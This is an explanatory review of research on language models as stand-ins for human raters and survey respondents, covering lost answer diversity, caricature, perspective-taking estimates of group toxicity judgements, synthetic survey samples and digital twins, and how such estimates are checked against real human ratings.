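The Think version lost most of its variety while learning from sample answers written by two other models. This stage also uses likelihood training, which rewards copying the examples, so the model was probably copying a narrow set. The Instruct version began from Think's first stage and regained some variety when it trained on answers from more sources. In both cases, the data seems to have mattered more than the objective.

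Training on people's preferences can narrow a model further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", a tendency for raters to prefer familiar text. The formula from Halpern and colleagues implies that strong preference training magnifies a small lead for such text. Raters' choices thus help flatten the models that developers might use in place of raters.

One of the four models in the 2023 study, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on a dataset without moralising answers and still flattened groups, so safety training is probably not the only cause. But the model was trained on sample answers, so its result does not show that base models flatten groups.

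*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three models that answered economic questions as members of political, income and religious groups. The tuned versions made people within a group too alike, with answers 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base versions' answers. They also exaggerated the differences between groups to roughly double their real size, while the base versions shrank them to about 70%.

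Base models are not always the better choice. *SimBench* (2025) finds them more accurate than tuned models on questions that divide people, but less accurate on questions where most people agree. Companies also rarely release base versions of their strongest models.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 98% and "no" 2%, a temperature of 1.4 raises "no" only to about 6%. Restoring a real split of 60–40 would take a temperature of about 9.6. The same setting applies to every word in a free-text answer, so unsuitable words become more likely too.

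Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its answers matched human answers on the number of unusual words but not on the other three measures of variety. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their tuned models at 1.5 and still found repetitive answers.

Another remedy is verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, then drawing from that list. This uses the model's knowledge of less common answers without making every word more random. The probabilities are still the model's own estimates, so when they describe a social group, someone has to check them against real people.

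### Caricature

A persona can also dominate an answer that should be about something else. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as text that sets a persona apart and exaggerates its distinguishing traits. Its test uses three sets of 100 texts: a persona on a topic, such as a non-binary person on computers; an unspecified "person" on the same topic; and the persona with no topic.

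A classifier first tries to distinguish the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, there is no caricature. Otherwise, the researchers use embeddings to draw an axis from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. They calculate

exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

where s is the average similarity to this axis of the persona's texts on the topic, s₀ is the figure for the unspecified person, and s₁ is the figure for the persona with no topic. If s is 0.1, s₀ is −0.2 and s₁ is 0.4, the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The texts are then halfway between a person discussing computers and a non-binary person with nothing to discuss except themselves.

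The non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores in forum comments simulated by GPT-4. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. Judging whether a particular message is toxic is a very specific task, which may be another reason Wang and colleagues found so little misportrayal in it.

The score does not compare personas with real people, and it can miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, yet when it was given no topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner for making cleaning easier. The score measures exaggeration against the texts a persona writes without a topic, so if those texts are stereotyped, the standard contains the stereotype too.

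### Profiles that explain too much

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how strongly a profile determines an answer. They built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes and personal values of one real European, and compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the real people's answers. Profiles explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. The variation they explained in the models' answers was equal to 62% of the total human variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12% as much variation as profiles left unexplained in people's answers.

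More detailed profiles do not always help. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on combinations such as "Black and Republican". In real surveys, a subgroup's opinions differed from the average by roughly the sum of the differences for its two identities. If a model used both identities, its error for the pair should be close to the sum of its errors for each identity.

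One identity's error alone was the better match in 75% to 82% of cases (78% for GPT-4o-mini). Because of random noise, this figure would have been 40% for a model that combined identities perfectly and 84% for one that used only a single identity. The models most often dropped race and religion, the two strongest influences on real opinion in these surveys. Instructing them to combine both identities did not help. A simulated panel member prompted as a Black LGBTQ+ woman may therefore answer as if the prompt had named only one of those identities.

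Developers who only want a wider range of ideas can use other kinds of persona instead of demographic ones. Wang and colleagues tried personality types, political leanings, star signs and random personas of at least five sentences, with details such as a cat named George. On three open-ended tasks, every model could produce its widest range of answers without personas based on race, gender, age or disability. Random personas usually did best, though some of their apparent variety came from answers that repeated details of the persona. Such personas can help identify objections to a forum's new rule, but they don't show how many of its users would raise them.

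## Estimating a group's average judgement

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time might still estimate a group's average judgement well, even though it is a poor stand-in for people who disagree. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this case for using models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They ask a model what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, a task known as perspective-taking, rather than telling it to be a woman and rate the comment. People asked the same question also have to guess, so the researchers treat people and models as estimators of the same unknown number and compare their errors.

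### Bias, variance and shared mistakes

Suppose k people, or k runs of a model, each estimate the share of a group that would object to a comment. The expected squared error of their average is

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

- μ is the bias, the distance between the true share and what such estimates average in the long run. Collecting more estimates of the same kind does not reduce it.
- V is the variance, which measures how widely single estimates scatter around their own average.
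- γ is the correlation between the estimators' errors. People who follow the same news may all misjudge a group in the same way, so the part γV remains however many of them answer.
- The last term is the part of the scatter that is not shared, and it shrinks as k grows.

The usual alternative is direct rating, in which members of the group say whether they find the comment toxic. If the members are a random sample, their answers have no bias and no shared error. The only error left is scatter, which for a yes-or-no question equals p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share of the group that finds the comment toxic. The table compares the two methods for a comment that 30% of a group would call toxic, using a model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01.

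| Estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's own answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average of four members | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| One model estimate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of fifty members | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

One model estimate is about as accurate as the average of four members' answers, even though the model is off by 20 points on average. A single member's answer is a poor estimate because it can only be 0 or 1, while the group's average is 0.3. Averaging more runs of the model reduces its variance but not its bias, so its mean squared error never falls below 0.04. Averaging six members' answers gives an error of 0.035, which is lower than any number of model runs can reach.

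The model's advantage also depends on how divided the group is. If 95% of members would object, a single member's answer has an expected squared error of 0.048, which matches the model's error.

### One model against several raters

The main test builds on data from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used 120 online comments. Half targeted women and half targeted men, with equal numbers of low, medium and high predicted toxicity. At least 50 women and 50 men in the United States gave their own rating of each comment, and the share who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the right answer. Another 258 people, who had not rated the comments, estimated those shares.

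Amin and colleagues added 97 non-binary participants, which gave about 15 direct ratings and three or four estimates per comment. They then asked models from several families the same question, with the same definitions of toxicity.

For all three gender groups, one estimate from any of three GPT models had lower error than one human estimate or one member's own rating. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as three to five direct ratings.

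Accuracy differed enough between model families to determine whether models or people were more accurate, and some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families. Adding definitions to the prompt generally helped the two open GPT models, while adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Averaging models from different families reduced the error a little, but the average was often still worse than the best single model.

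The published bias figures understate the models' errors because positive and negative errors cancel when averaged across comments. A model that is 20 points too high on half the comments and 20 points too low on the rest has an average bias of zero, but its squared error is 0.04, since squared errors can't cancel. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the answers, because Duan and colleagues put their ratings online in 2025.

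Chatbots' estimates vary little partly because of the same uniformity that makes them understate differences within groups. Amin and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B. Tuning cut the variance of the model's estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. The tuned model was still more accurate when each model gave one estimate. The researchers suspect that safety training raises toxicity estimates.

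### How well people judge other people's views

Duan and colleagues found that people underestimate how many others will object to toxic comments and overestimate how many will object to harmless ones. When every answer cost the same, asking people to estimate a group's view was always less accurate than asking the group's members for their own views. The estimates varied less but had much more bias.

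People estimated the views of their own gender more accurately. Women's estimates of men's judgements were further off than men's estimates of women's. Estimates of the other gender's answers improved when people had to estimate both genders' answers side by side.

Amin and colleagues explain these errors by separating bias into two parts. One comes from whom the estimator has in mind, and the other from how the estimator turns that picture into a number. If the parts are a and b, the squared bias is

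(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Suppose a man is estimating how women would react to a comment about harassment. He thinks mainly of women he knows who would shrug it off, which lowers his estimate by 0.1, and his own tolerance for such comments lowers it by another 0.1. His total bias is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, twice the sum of the two errors' separate squares. A model learns about women mostly from its original training text, and how it turns that knowledge into a number depends largely on later tuning, so there is less reason to expect its two errors to be in the same direction.

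This account is plausible, but the experiment could not measure its two parts separately. The account also does not explain why women had more trouble estimating men's views than men had estimating women's.

Human estimates can still be worth buying when members of a group are hard to find. When a member cost ten times as much as an outsider, ten outsiders' estimates were more accurate than one member's direct rating. On small budgets, the best results came from combining many outsiders' estimates with one to three direct ratings. Duan and colleagues work out each outsider's typical error separately for toxic and harmless comments, subtract it, and use the direct ratings to correct the result.

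A model's estimate could replace the outsiders' answers. In the example above, averaging that estimate with the mean of four members' answers gives an expected squared error of about 0.026, the same as the mean of eight members' answers.

### Narrow groups and differences between groups

Amin and colleagues tested estimates for narrower groups using the part of DICES with more than 100 raters per conversation. All 16 models became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for less common racial groups. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training text about such groups.

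Chance may explain some of the error. Each model's estimate is compared with the average of the group's available ratings, and when there are few ratings, the sampling error in that average adds to the model's measured error. On a comment that 30% of a group would call toxic, this adds about 0.004 to the squared error with 54 raters and 0.014 with 15. The same problem affects the somewhat higher errors for non-binary people. But chance can't explain all of it, because several models improved as the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education.

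A model can have low error without capturing how a particular group's judgements differ from another's. Suppose 70% of women and 60% of men would call a comment toxic, and a model estimates 65% for both. Its squared error is only 0.0025 for each group, but it misses the 10-point difference between them. Amin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the estimated gap between two groups tracked the real gap across comments.

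| Estimator | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| People estimating their own group | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

These are correlations, so 1 would mean that the estimated gaps tracked the real ones perfectly. For gaps between women and men, the best models did about as well as people, but neither did very well. For gaps between men and non-binary people, human estimates were significantly better than those of several models, and only GPT-5.1 at low or moderate reasoning effort came close.

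Nobody could predict the gaps between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues say the two groups largely agreed, citing a spread of 0.032 in the real gaps. With 15 non-binary raters per comment, chance alone should produce a standard deviation larger than 0.032. If the figure is instead a variance, the standard deviation is about 18 percentage points, and the groups agreed less closely than Amin and colleagues say.

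Piot and Parapar (2026) are also less optimistic in *From Self to Other*. They told three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to adopt an identity, such as a woman, and predict how another group, such as men, would judge a comment. This brought Llama 3.1 closer to the other group's real judgements, hardly changed Nemo's answers and had only weak effects on Qwen 3. No model matched people on all three tests, which covered disagreement between groups, reactions to comments about one's own group and predictions about other groups.

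The models in this study had to answer yes or no, which loses most of the information a percentage would give. The study's source dataset also has only three or four ratings per comment on average, so a group's "majority" may often be one person. The results are better evidence against asking mid-sized models to answer as a member of a group than against asking a strong model for a percentage.

### Does reasoning help?

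Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Amin and colleagues compared estimates with this feature on and off and found that it often made them worse. For a comment that included the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B wrote in its reasoning that non-binary people were not the target because they are not men. It estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, but the real figure was 89%.

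The researchers call this "criterion drift". The model stops estimating how many people would object and starts checking whether the comment fits a definition. In their examples, this lowered the estimates, which made them more accurate for models that had started too high and less accurate for the others. Non-binary raters called the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's estimates averaged 79%, so lowering them improved accuracy. Qwen3 32B's averaged 61% and GPT-5.4 nano's 59%, and reasoning moved both further from the raters' average. The criterion drift explanation is based on a preliminary reading of output from two model families.

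Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found something similar when they named no social group and asked models what share of all raters would apply a label, such as "hate speech". They compared ordinary chat models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. The table shows how far the models' estimates were from the real share on average, in percentage points, on items where at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority. The figures are averages over five model sizes, with no examples in the prompt.

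| Task | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Prompting a chat model to think step by step improved its results on every task, and the reasoning-trained models always did worse than a chat model prompted this way. Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases where the two disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model's output relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guideline in the same way, which is close to criterion drift. The chat model's output was more likely to take people's different backgrounds into account.

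None of these averages is impressive, because on items this divided, answering "50%" every time would never be off by more than 17 points. The test is therefore a better measure of whether a model predicts a split than of whether it correctly predicts which way opinion leans.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that reasoning about demographics helps, which seems to contradict Amin's result. But the reasoning did not improve estimates of a group's average rating, the quantity closest to what Amin's team measured. The prompted models had a squared error of 0.235 with the reasoning and 0.230 with the profile alone. All the models wrote a few sentences about the post before answering, and the reasoning about demographics added at most three more.

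In the same study, reasoning sometimes increased error. Unguided step-by-step reasoning without a profile raised GPT-4o-mini's group-level error from 0.265 to 0.312. With a profile, it made almost no difference (0.211 without reasoning and 0.209 with it).

The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. They also tested different kinds of reasoning. Wang's team turned off built-in reasoning in all but one of the prompted models that had it, while Amin's team tested that feature. A few sentences about who might disagree probably do little harm, but long reasoning by a model trained to find one right answer can lead it away from the question. A direct test would compare both kinds of reasoning in the same model on the same comments.

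### What a good average leaves out

For a single yes-or-no question, the share who say yes also determines how much people disagree. This isn't true when there are more than two possible answers. If 60% of a group rate a comment "toxic" or "very toxic", we can't tell from that figure how many chose "very toxic". Shares for separate comments also don't show whether the same people object each time. If two comments each offend half of a forum's women, together they might offend anywhere from half of them to all of them.

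*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can get averages roughly right but the spread wrong. It uses an unpublished 2010 experiment, which models are unlikely to have seen, in which Koreans said how many packets of instant noodles they would buy under 12 special offers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of ten models at predicting which offers would sell more, with a correlation of 0.77. But the earth mover's distance between its answers and people's was 1.47 packets. Repeating the overall spread of human answers for every offer gave a distance of 0.64, better than any model. Telling models to reason first made the match worse.

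A percentage also leaves out people's reasons. Moderators who learn that 40% of deaf users dislike a joke still do not know whether those users object to a particular word or to the whole premise, which they need to know to write a rule. The moderators could ask the model to explain, but the "MEN ARE TRASH" case shows that a model's explanation can be far from how people read a comment.

Opinions also change, and a model learns about them mostly from text written before its training ended. Suppose a group reclaims an insult, and the share who object to it falls from 60% to 35%. A model that still estimates 60% has a squared error of 0.063, and its repeated estimates will agree as closely as before. The average of twenty new direct ratings would have an expected squared error of 0.011 and would probably reveal the change. Amin and colleagues recommend regular human checks partly because a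 stable but wrong estimate can become entrenched.

### Who supplies the ratings

To find a model's bias, researchers have to compare its estimates with the judgements of real members of the group, because running the model again shows only its variance. In Amin's study, hundreds of women, men and non-binary people supplied those judgements, so the evidence for replacing direct ratings with a model's estimates relied on direct ratings.

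A forum can check a model with only two ratings per comment if they come from different, randomly chosen members and the forum checks many comments. For each comment, the forum subtracts each member's answer (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic) from the model's estimate of the share of members who would call it toxic, then multiplies the two differences. The average of these products over many comments estimates the model's mean squared error. For example, if the true share is 30% and the model estimates 50%, the product is 0.25 when the two members agree, which happens 58% of the time, and −0.25 when they disagree. The average is 0.25 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point error. The pairs should involve many different people, because if two unusually strict members rated everything, an accurate model would look too lenient.

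Collecting ratings from members of a large group is cheap. Amin and colleagues paid non-binary raters $1.40 for 24 comments, or about six cents per rating. At that rate, 50 ratings of one comment would cost about $3, before recruitment fees. A model saves much money only when a forum has very many comments to judge.

Members of small groups can be hard to recruit. Amin and colleagues could recruit only enough non-binary participants for about 15 direct ratings per comment, and each further condition, such as living in a particular place, shrinks the pool. A model's estimate is most useful to a forum when a group's members are hard to reach, but that is also when the forum has the fewest ratings to check the estimate against. A model that works for women in general may still fail for a smaller group of women, because its bias can differ between the two groups.

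## Simulated survey populations

Survey researchers have extended demographic prompting from single judgements to whole polls. They describe hundreds or thousands of people to a language model, one at a time, have it fill in a questionnaire as each person, and analyse the answers as if real people had given them. Each simulated person is a synthetic respondent, and researchers often call the whole set a silicon sample. Companies now sell these samples, promising answers within minutes for much less than a poll costs.

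### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues set out the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They took the attributes of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each set into a persona for the language model GPT-3. The model then predicted how each respondent had voted, and the researchers could check its predictions against the survey.

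Argyle et al. tested whether a language model had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that background, attitudes and behaviour are related in its answers as they are among real people, including within subgroups. The voters it simulated reproduced many of the patterns in the US data. But voting is a favourable test, because the facts that surveys record about people are far better at explaining how they vote than how they make subjective ratings, as Hu and Collier found.

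Objections soon followed. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used the earth mover's distance to compare models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only a little closer to that group's. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT personas based on ANES respondents. Its answers varied too little between personas and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the run.

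### Pew's digital twins

In 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tried the method on its own panel. Pew gave a language model each panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers, and asked the model to complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). A simulated copy of a particular real person is called a digital twin.

Pew published the results on 30 September in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

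The test conditions favoured the model in two ways. It had each person's earlier answers as well as their demographics. Each twin also represented a member of the panel that supplied the real answers, so a badly chosen mix of personas is unlikely to have caused the errors.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* gives some idea of how large such errors can be, though Verasight sells access to human respondents and so has a stake in the answer. Its twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. Training data probably includes many polls about Trump's approval but cannot include any on a question that nobody has asked before.

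Adding more twins barely reduced the average error, which was 6.8 points with 500 twins and 6.7 with 5,000. In a random sample of real people, the same increase in sample size would cut the standard error of a percentage near 50% from 2.2 points to 0.7. A standard error calculated from synthetic answers would shrink in the same way, so the larger synthetic sample would look about three times as precise even though its average error was nearly the same.

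### Right totals, wrong groups

Suppose half of a country supports party A and half supports party B, and a poll asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The table shows the share who say yes among real people and in two synthetic samples.

| | Party A | Party B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Synthetic sample that exaggerates | 90% | 10% | 50% |
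| Synthetic sample that flattens | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In both synthetic samples, the total is exactly right but the figures for both parties are wrong. A journalist would conclude from the first that the country is bitterly divided, and from the second that party makes no difference. The error in the total is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by size, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors about small groups also barely affect the total. If a model is off by 30 points on a group that makes up 5% of the population, the total moves by only 1.5 points.

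Verasight repeatedly found larger errors for subgroups than for whole samples. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarises its first tests, in which synthetic samples came within four points of real totals on common political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. In the digital-twin study, the error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Some of the error for the smallest groups must come from sampling error in the human data, since a percentage based on 50 real people is typically off by five or six points. Sampling error would not explain the errors for Democrats and Republicans, who make up a large part of any US sample.

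Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that the accuracy of synthetic respondents fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This counts against the hope that synthetic respondents could represent people whom pollsters struggle to reach.

The errors ran in different directions across the studies. Pew's twins exaggerated group differences, while Verasight's pulled every party towards an even split. The models that Wang and colleagues tested also made groups look too similar. How researchers collect the answers may partly explain this. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a supporter of party A will say yes and a 40% chance for party B. If every synthetic respondent gives the likelier answer, the sample shows 100% of party A saying yes and 0% of party B. If the researchers average the probabilities instead, as Wang's team did, it shows 60% and 40%. The near-universal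 answers in Pew's study look more like the first case.

### Totals without respondents

A model can also match a survey's totals without simulating any individual respondent. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026), by a researcher at Minds AI Labs, used questions that let people tick every option that applies to them. The main analysis covered three such questions, two from the United States and one from Germany. Models answered as up to 500 people, each described by four attributes, such as gender, age, region and education.

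In about half of cases, no simulated respondent selected a given option. Two of the five models produced no simulated Americans who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. The typical person with any given profile has not visited one, so a model that always gives the typical answer never simulates anyone who has.

Doudkin then skipped the personas and asked the same models what percentage of the population would tick each option. The average error was 6.27 points, compared with 12.39 for the simulated people, and the direct question did better in all nine comparisons. Asking each persona how likely it was to tick each option, instead of asking it to choose, reduced the average error to 5.34 points, but this method beat the direct question in only four of the nine comparisons.

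This undermines the common sales argument that a synthetic panel is useful because it matches a published poll. The same model might have matched the poll better without the panel. The published results may also have been in its training data. To reduce that risk, Doudkin calculated previously unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups. Neither the panel nor the direct question was more accurate than using the national percentages for every group.

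### Combinations of answers

A synthetic sample can have the right percentages for each question in every group and still include people with combinations of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose half of a country wants lower taxes, the other half wants more public spending, and nobody wants both. If each simulated person answered the two questions independently, the sample would match both percentages, but about a quarter of its members would want both.

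Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, test for this by comparing people's answers to 100 questions at once. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. For each real person, the researchers find the nearest synthetic respondent and the nearest other real person. They then calculate the respondent coverage gap:

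gap = (95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest synthetic respondent) / (95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person)

If 95% of real people are within 0.30 of another real person but only within 0.36 of a synthetic one, the gap is 0.36/0.30 = 1.2. A gap of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

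The researchers compared six language models with two simple statistical methods on the US part of the World Values Survey and on ANES.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Random answers in the right proportions for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Random answers that also keep the correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

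The second row describes people whose views on one question are unrelated to their views on any other. They still covered the real population better than the language models did. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the same human answers they used for scoring. But when the researchers adjusted the language models' answers to the right proportions too, the gaps fell only to between 1.13 and 1.23, which was better than random answers without correlations but worse than random answers with them. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes came close to the second row or beat it, but no setting matched the third.

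The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B simulated people who resembled the most typical respondents, but none who resembled the unusual ones. On ANES, Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-5.4 nano more often produced combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the survey.

### Withholding or swapping the profile

Wang and colleagues tested how much a synthetic respondent depends on having the right demographic profile. They used one dataset of 1,000 members of Pew's panel and 63 questions about economic inequality, and another of 1,513 Americans and 27 questions about national identity and citizenship. For each question, a model received eight of the person's answers to other questions. It also received either the person's own 15-item profile, the profile of another respondent chosen at random, or no profile. On the Pew data, some versions used a census record or an invented persona instead.

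The value of the profile depended on what the researchers wanted to estimate:

- For individual answers, the person's own profile added little to the eight earlier answers.
- For the whole population, profiles improved the estimates, but with the 11 open-weight models most of the improvement remained when the profile came from the census or an invented persona. The gain therefore did not depend much on knowing who the respondent was.
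- For differences between groups, only the person's own profile helped. A model without it has to guess someone's religion or party from eight answers, and it reproduces the real gaps less well.

The last result seems to justify giving the model the attribute that defines each group, but Wang and colleagues found that the models relied more on this label than on what the person had said. They sorted the answers with swapped profiles in two ways. If a prompt combined a Protestant's earlier answers with a Catholic's profile, the model's answer counted as Protestant when sorted by the real person and as Catholic when sorted by the prompt. More group differences appeared when the answers were sorted by the prompt.

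A synthetic panel can therefore pass a standard check, reproducing a known gap between groups, just by associating opinions with group labels. On a new question, the gap it shows may reflect only the model's assumption about the group. In this study, the models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin, and they persisted in larger models.

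Adding the profile also increases the privacy risk to the real person. Four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of the people in the Pew sample, the eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the two combined singled out 90%.

### Answers fixed by the profile

Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 European personas. Profiles explained only 19% of the variation in real people's answers, so a real person's answer correlated with the average answer for their profile at √0.19, or 0.44. The correlation with the same average was 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers therefore followed the profile averages more closely than real people's answers did.

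They were much worse at matching individuals. Their answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the person behind each persona. If Gemini's answers reflected nothing about a person beyond the profile, the expected correlation would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, so there is little sign that the answers captured anything more about individuals.

The synthetic answers were also simpler. Across 15 questions, people's opinions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while the models' varied along about five. Personal values, such as the importance of tradition, accounted for over half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third of people's.

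Suchecki and Florès then removed attributes from the prompt. When they withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation the profile had produced, and the answers then depended on a few of the remaining attributes. A pollster who deletes race from a persona to avoid stereotypes may therefore get answers that depend on religion or education instead.

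### Long interviews and past answers

A longer description might help if a short profile includes too little about a person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey as each person. It matched their answers 85% as well as they did themselves when they answered again two weeks later. For a person who repeats 80% of their own answers, the model would get 68% right. The model was more accurate with interviews than with demographic descriptions, and its accuracy differed less between racial and political groups.

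Other twins have done far worse. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was based on a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, so they shared about 4% of their variation. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

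The two results use different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a model that says yes for everyone is right 90% of the time but can't identify who says no. Park's 85% counts matching answers, so questions that most people answer the same way raise it, while a correlation measures only how well the model tells people apart. The kind of information may also matter, since an interview lets people explain their reasons, while a questionnaire records only their choices. The questions in the 19 studies were also often quite unlike the earlier ones. Past ratings, too, predict a rater's verdicts best when they concern similar cases.

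A simulated population could answer each question accurately and still be unrealistic, because it may misrepresent which attitudes go together. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park's team acknowledges this limitation in its own simulated people.

### Forecasts, pilots and sales tests

The case for language models is strongest when they predict something that researchers can later observe. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist sceptical of silicon samples, sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast an election, because the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. He also cites new work in which language models predicted the results of randomised trials surprisingly well. Predictions of public opinion are harder to check, because the only count is what people tell pollsters, and a model's prediction doesn't measure that.

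Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic polls with real surveys in 14 races. The synthetic polls missed the margin between the main parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. With so few races, one or two upsets could account for much of that difference.

Market researchers often need only a ranking, such as which of several toothpastes people are most likely to buy. Suchecki and Florès describe a system that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A language model writes a free-text reaction, and software turns it into a score by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the system's rankings reached about 90% of the consistency that people show when asked twice. A ranking can be right even when errors make the percentages wrong, because a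 model that overrates every product equally still puts them in the right order.

Defenders of synthetic respondents most often suggest using them to pilot a questionnaire. Suchecki and Florès support this use, along with exploring the likely direction of opinion and comparing broad segments of the population. They reject using synthetic respondents as twins of individuals or to study differences within a segment. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) is stricter, accepting a model's averages as a cheap first estimate but not as a replacement for a pilot or a pretest. A model may well spot a question that asks two things at once, but it is less likely to show how many tired people will misread that question.

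Synthetic pilots are also a poor basis for deciding how many people to survey, because their answers vary too little. In that study's main tests, the standard deviation of a typical item was 0.24 to 0.59 times the human value. The sample needed for a given margin of error rises with the square of the standard deviation, so a planner who relied on the synthetic answers would recruit between 6% and 35% of the people required.

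### Checks against human answers

Wang and colleagues propose that survey organisations first test a model on questions they have already asked, separately for each kind of estimate. A model that passes for national totals may still fail for differences between religions. The other studies suggest also testing whether the synthetic panel beats simpler methods, such as asking the model directly for a percentage or assuming that everyone answers as other people did. They also suggest testing whether the results change when the prompt is rearranged. Kennedy and colleagues found that presenting the same facts about respondents in a different order could change overall results by ten points or more.

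Checking a simulated survey against human answers requires that the answers come from humans. Recht asks whether anyone should trust an online panel that disagrees with a silicon sample. The answer depends on how the organisation recruits its panel. The Pew Research Center gives the example of a fraudster whose five bot accounts each take 200 surveys a day at a dollar a survey, earning $30,000 a month. This is possible in opt-in surveys, which anyone can join. Pew chooses its own panel members, limits each to one account and sends them fewer than two surveys a month on average.

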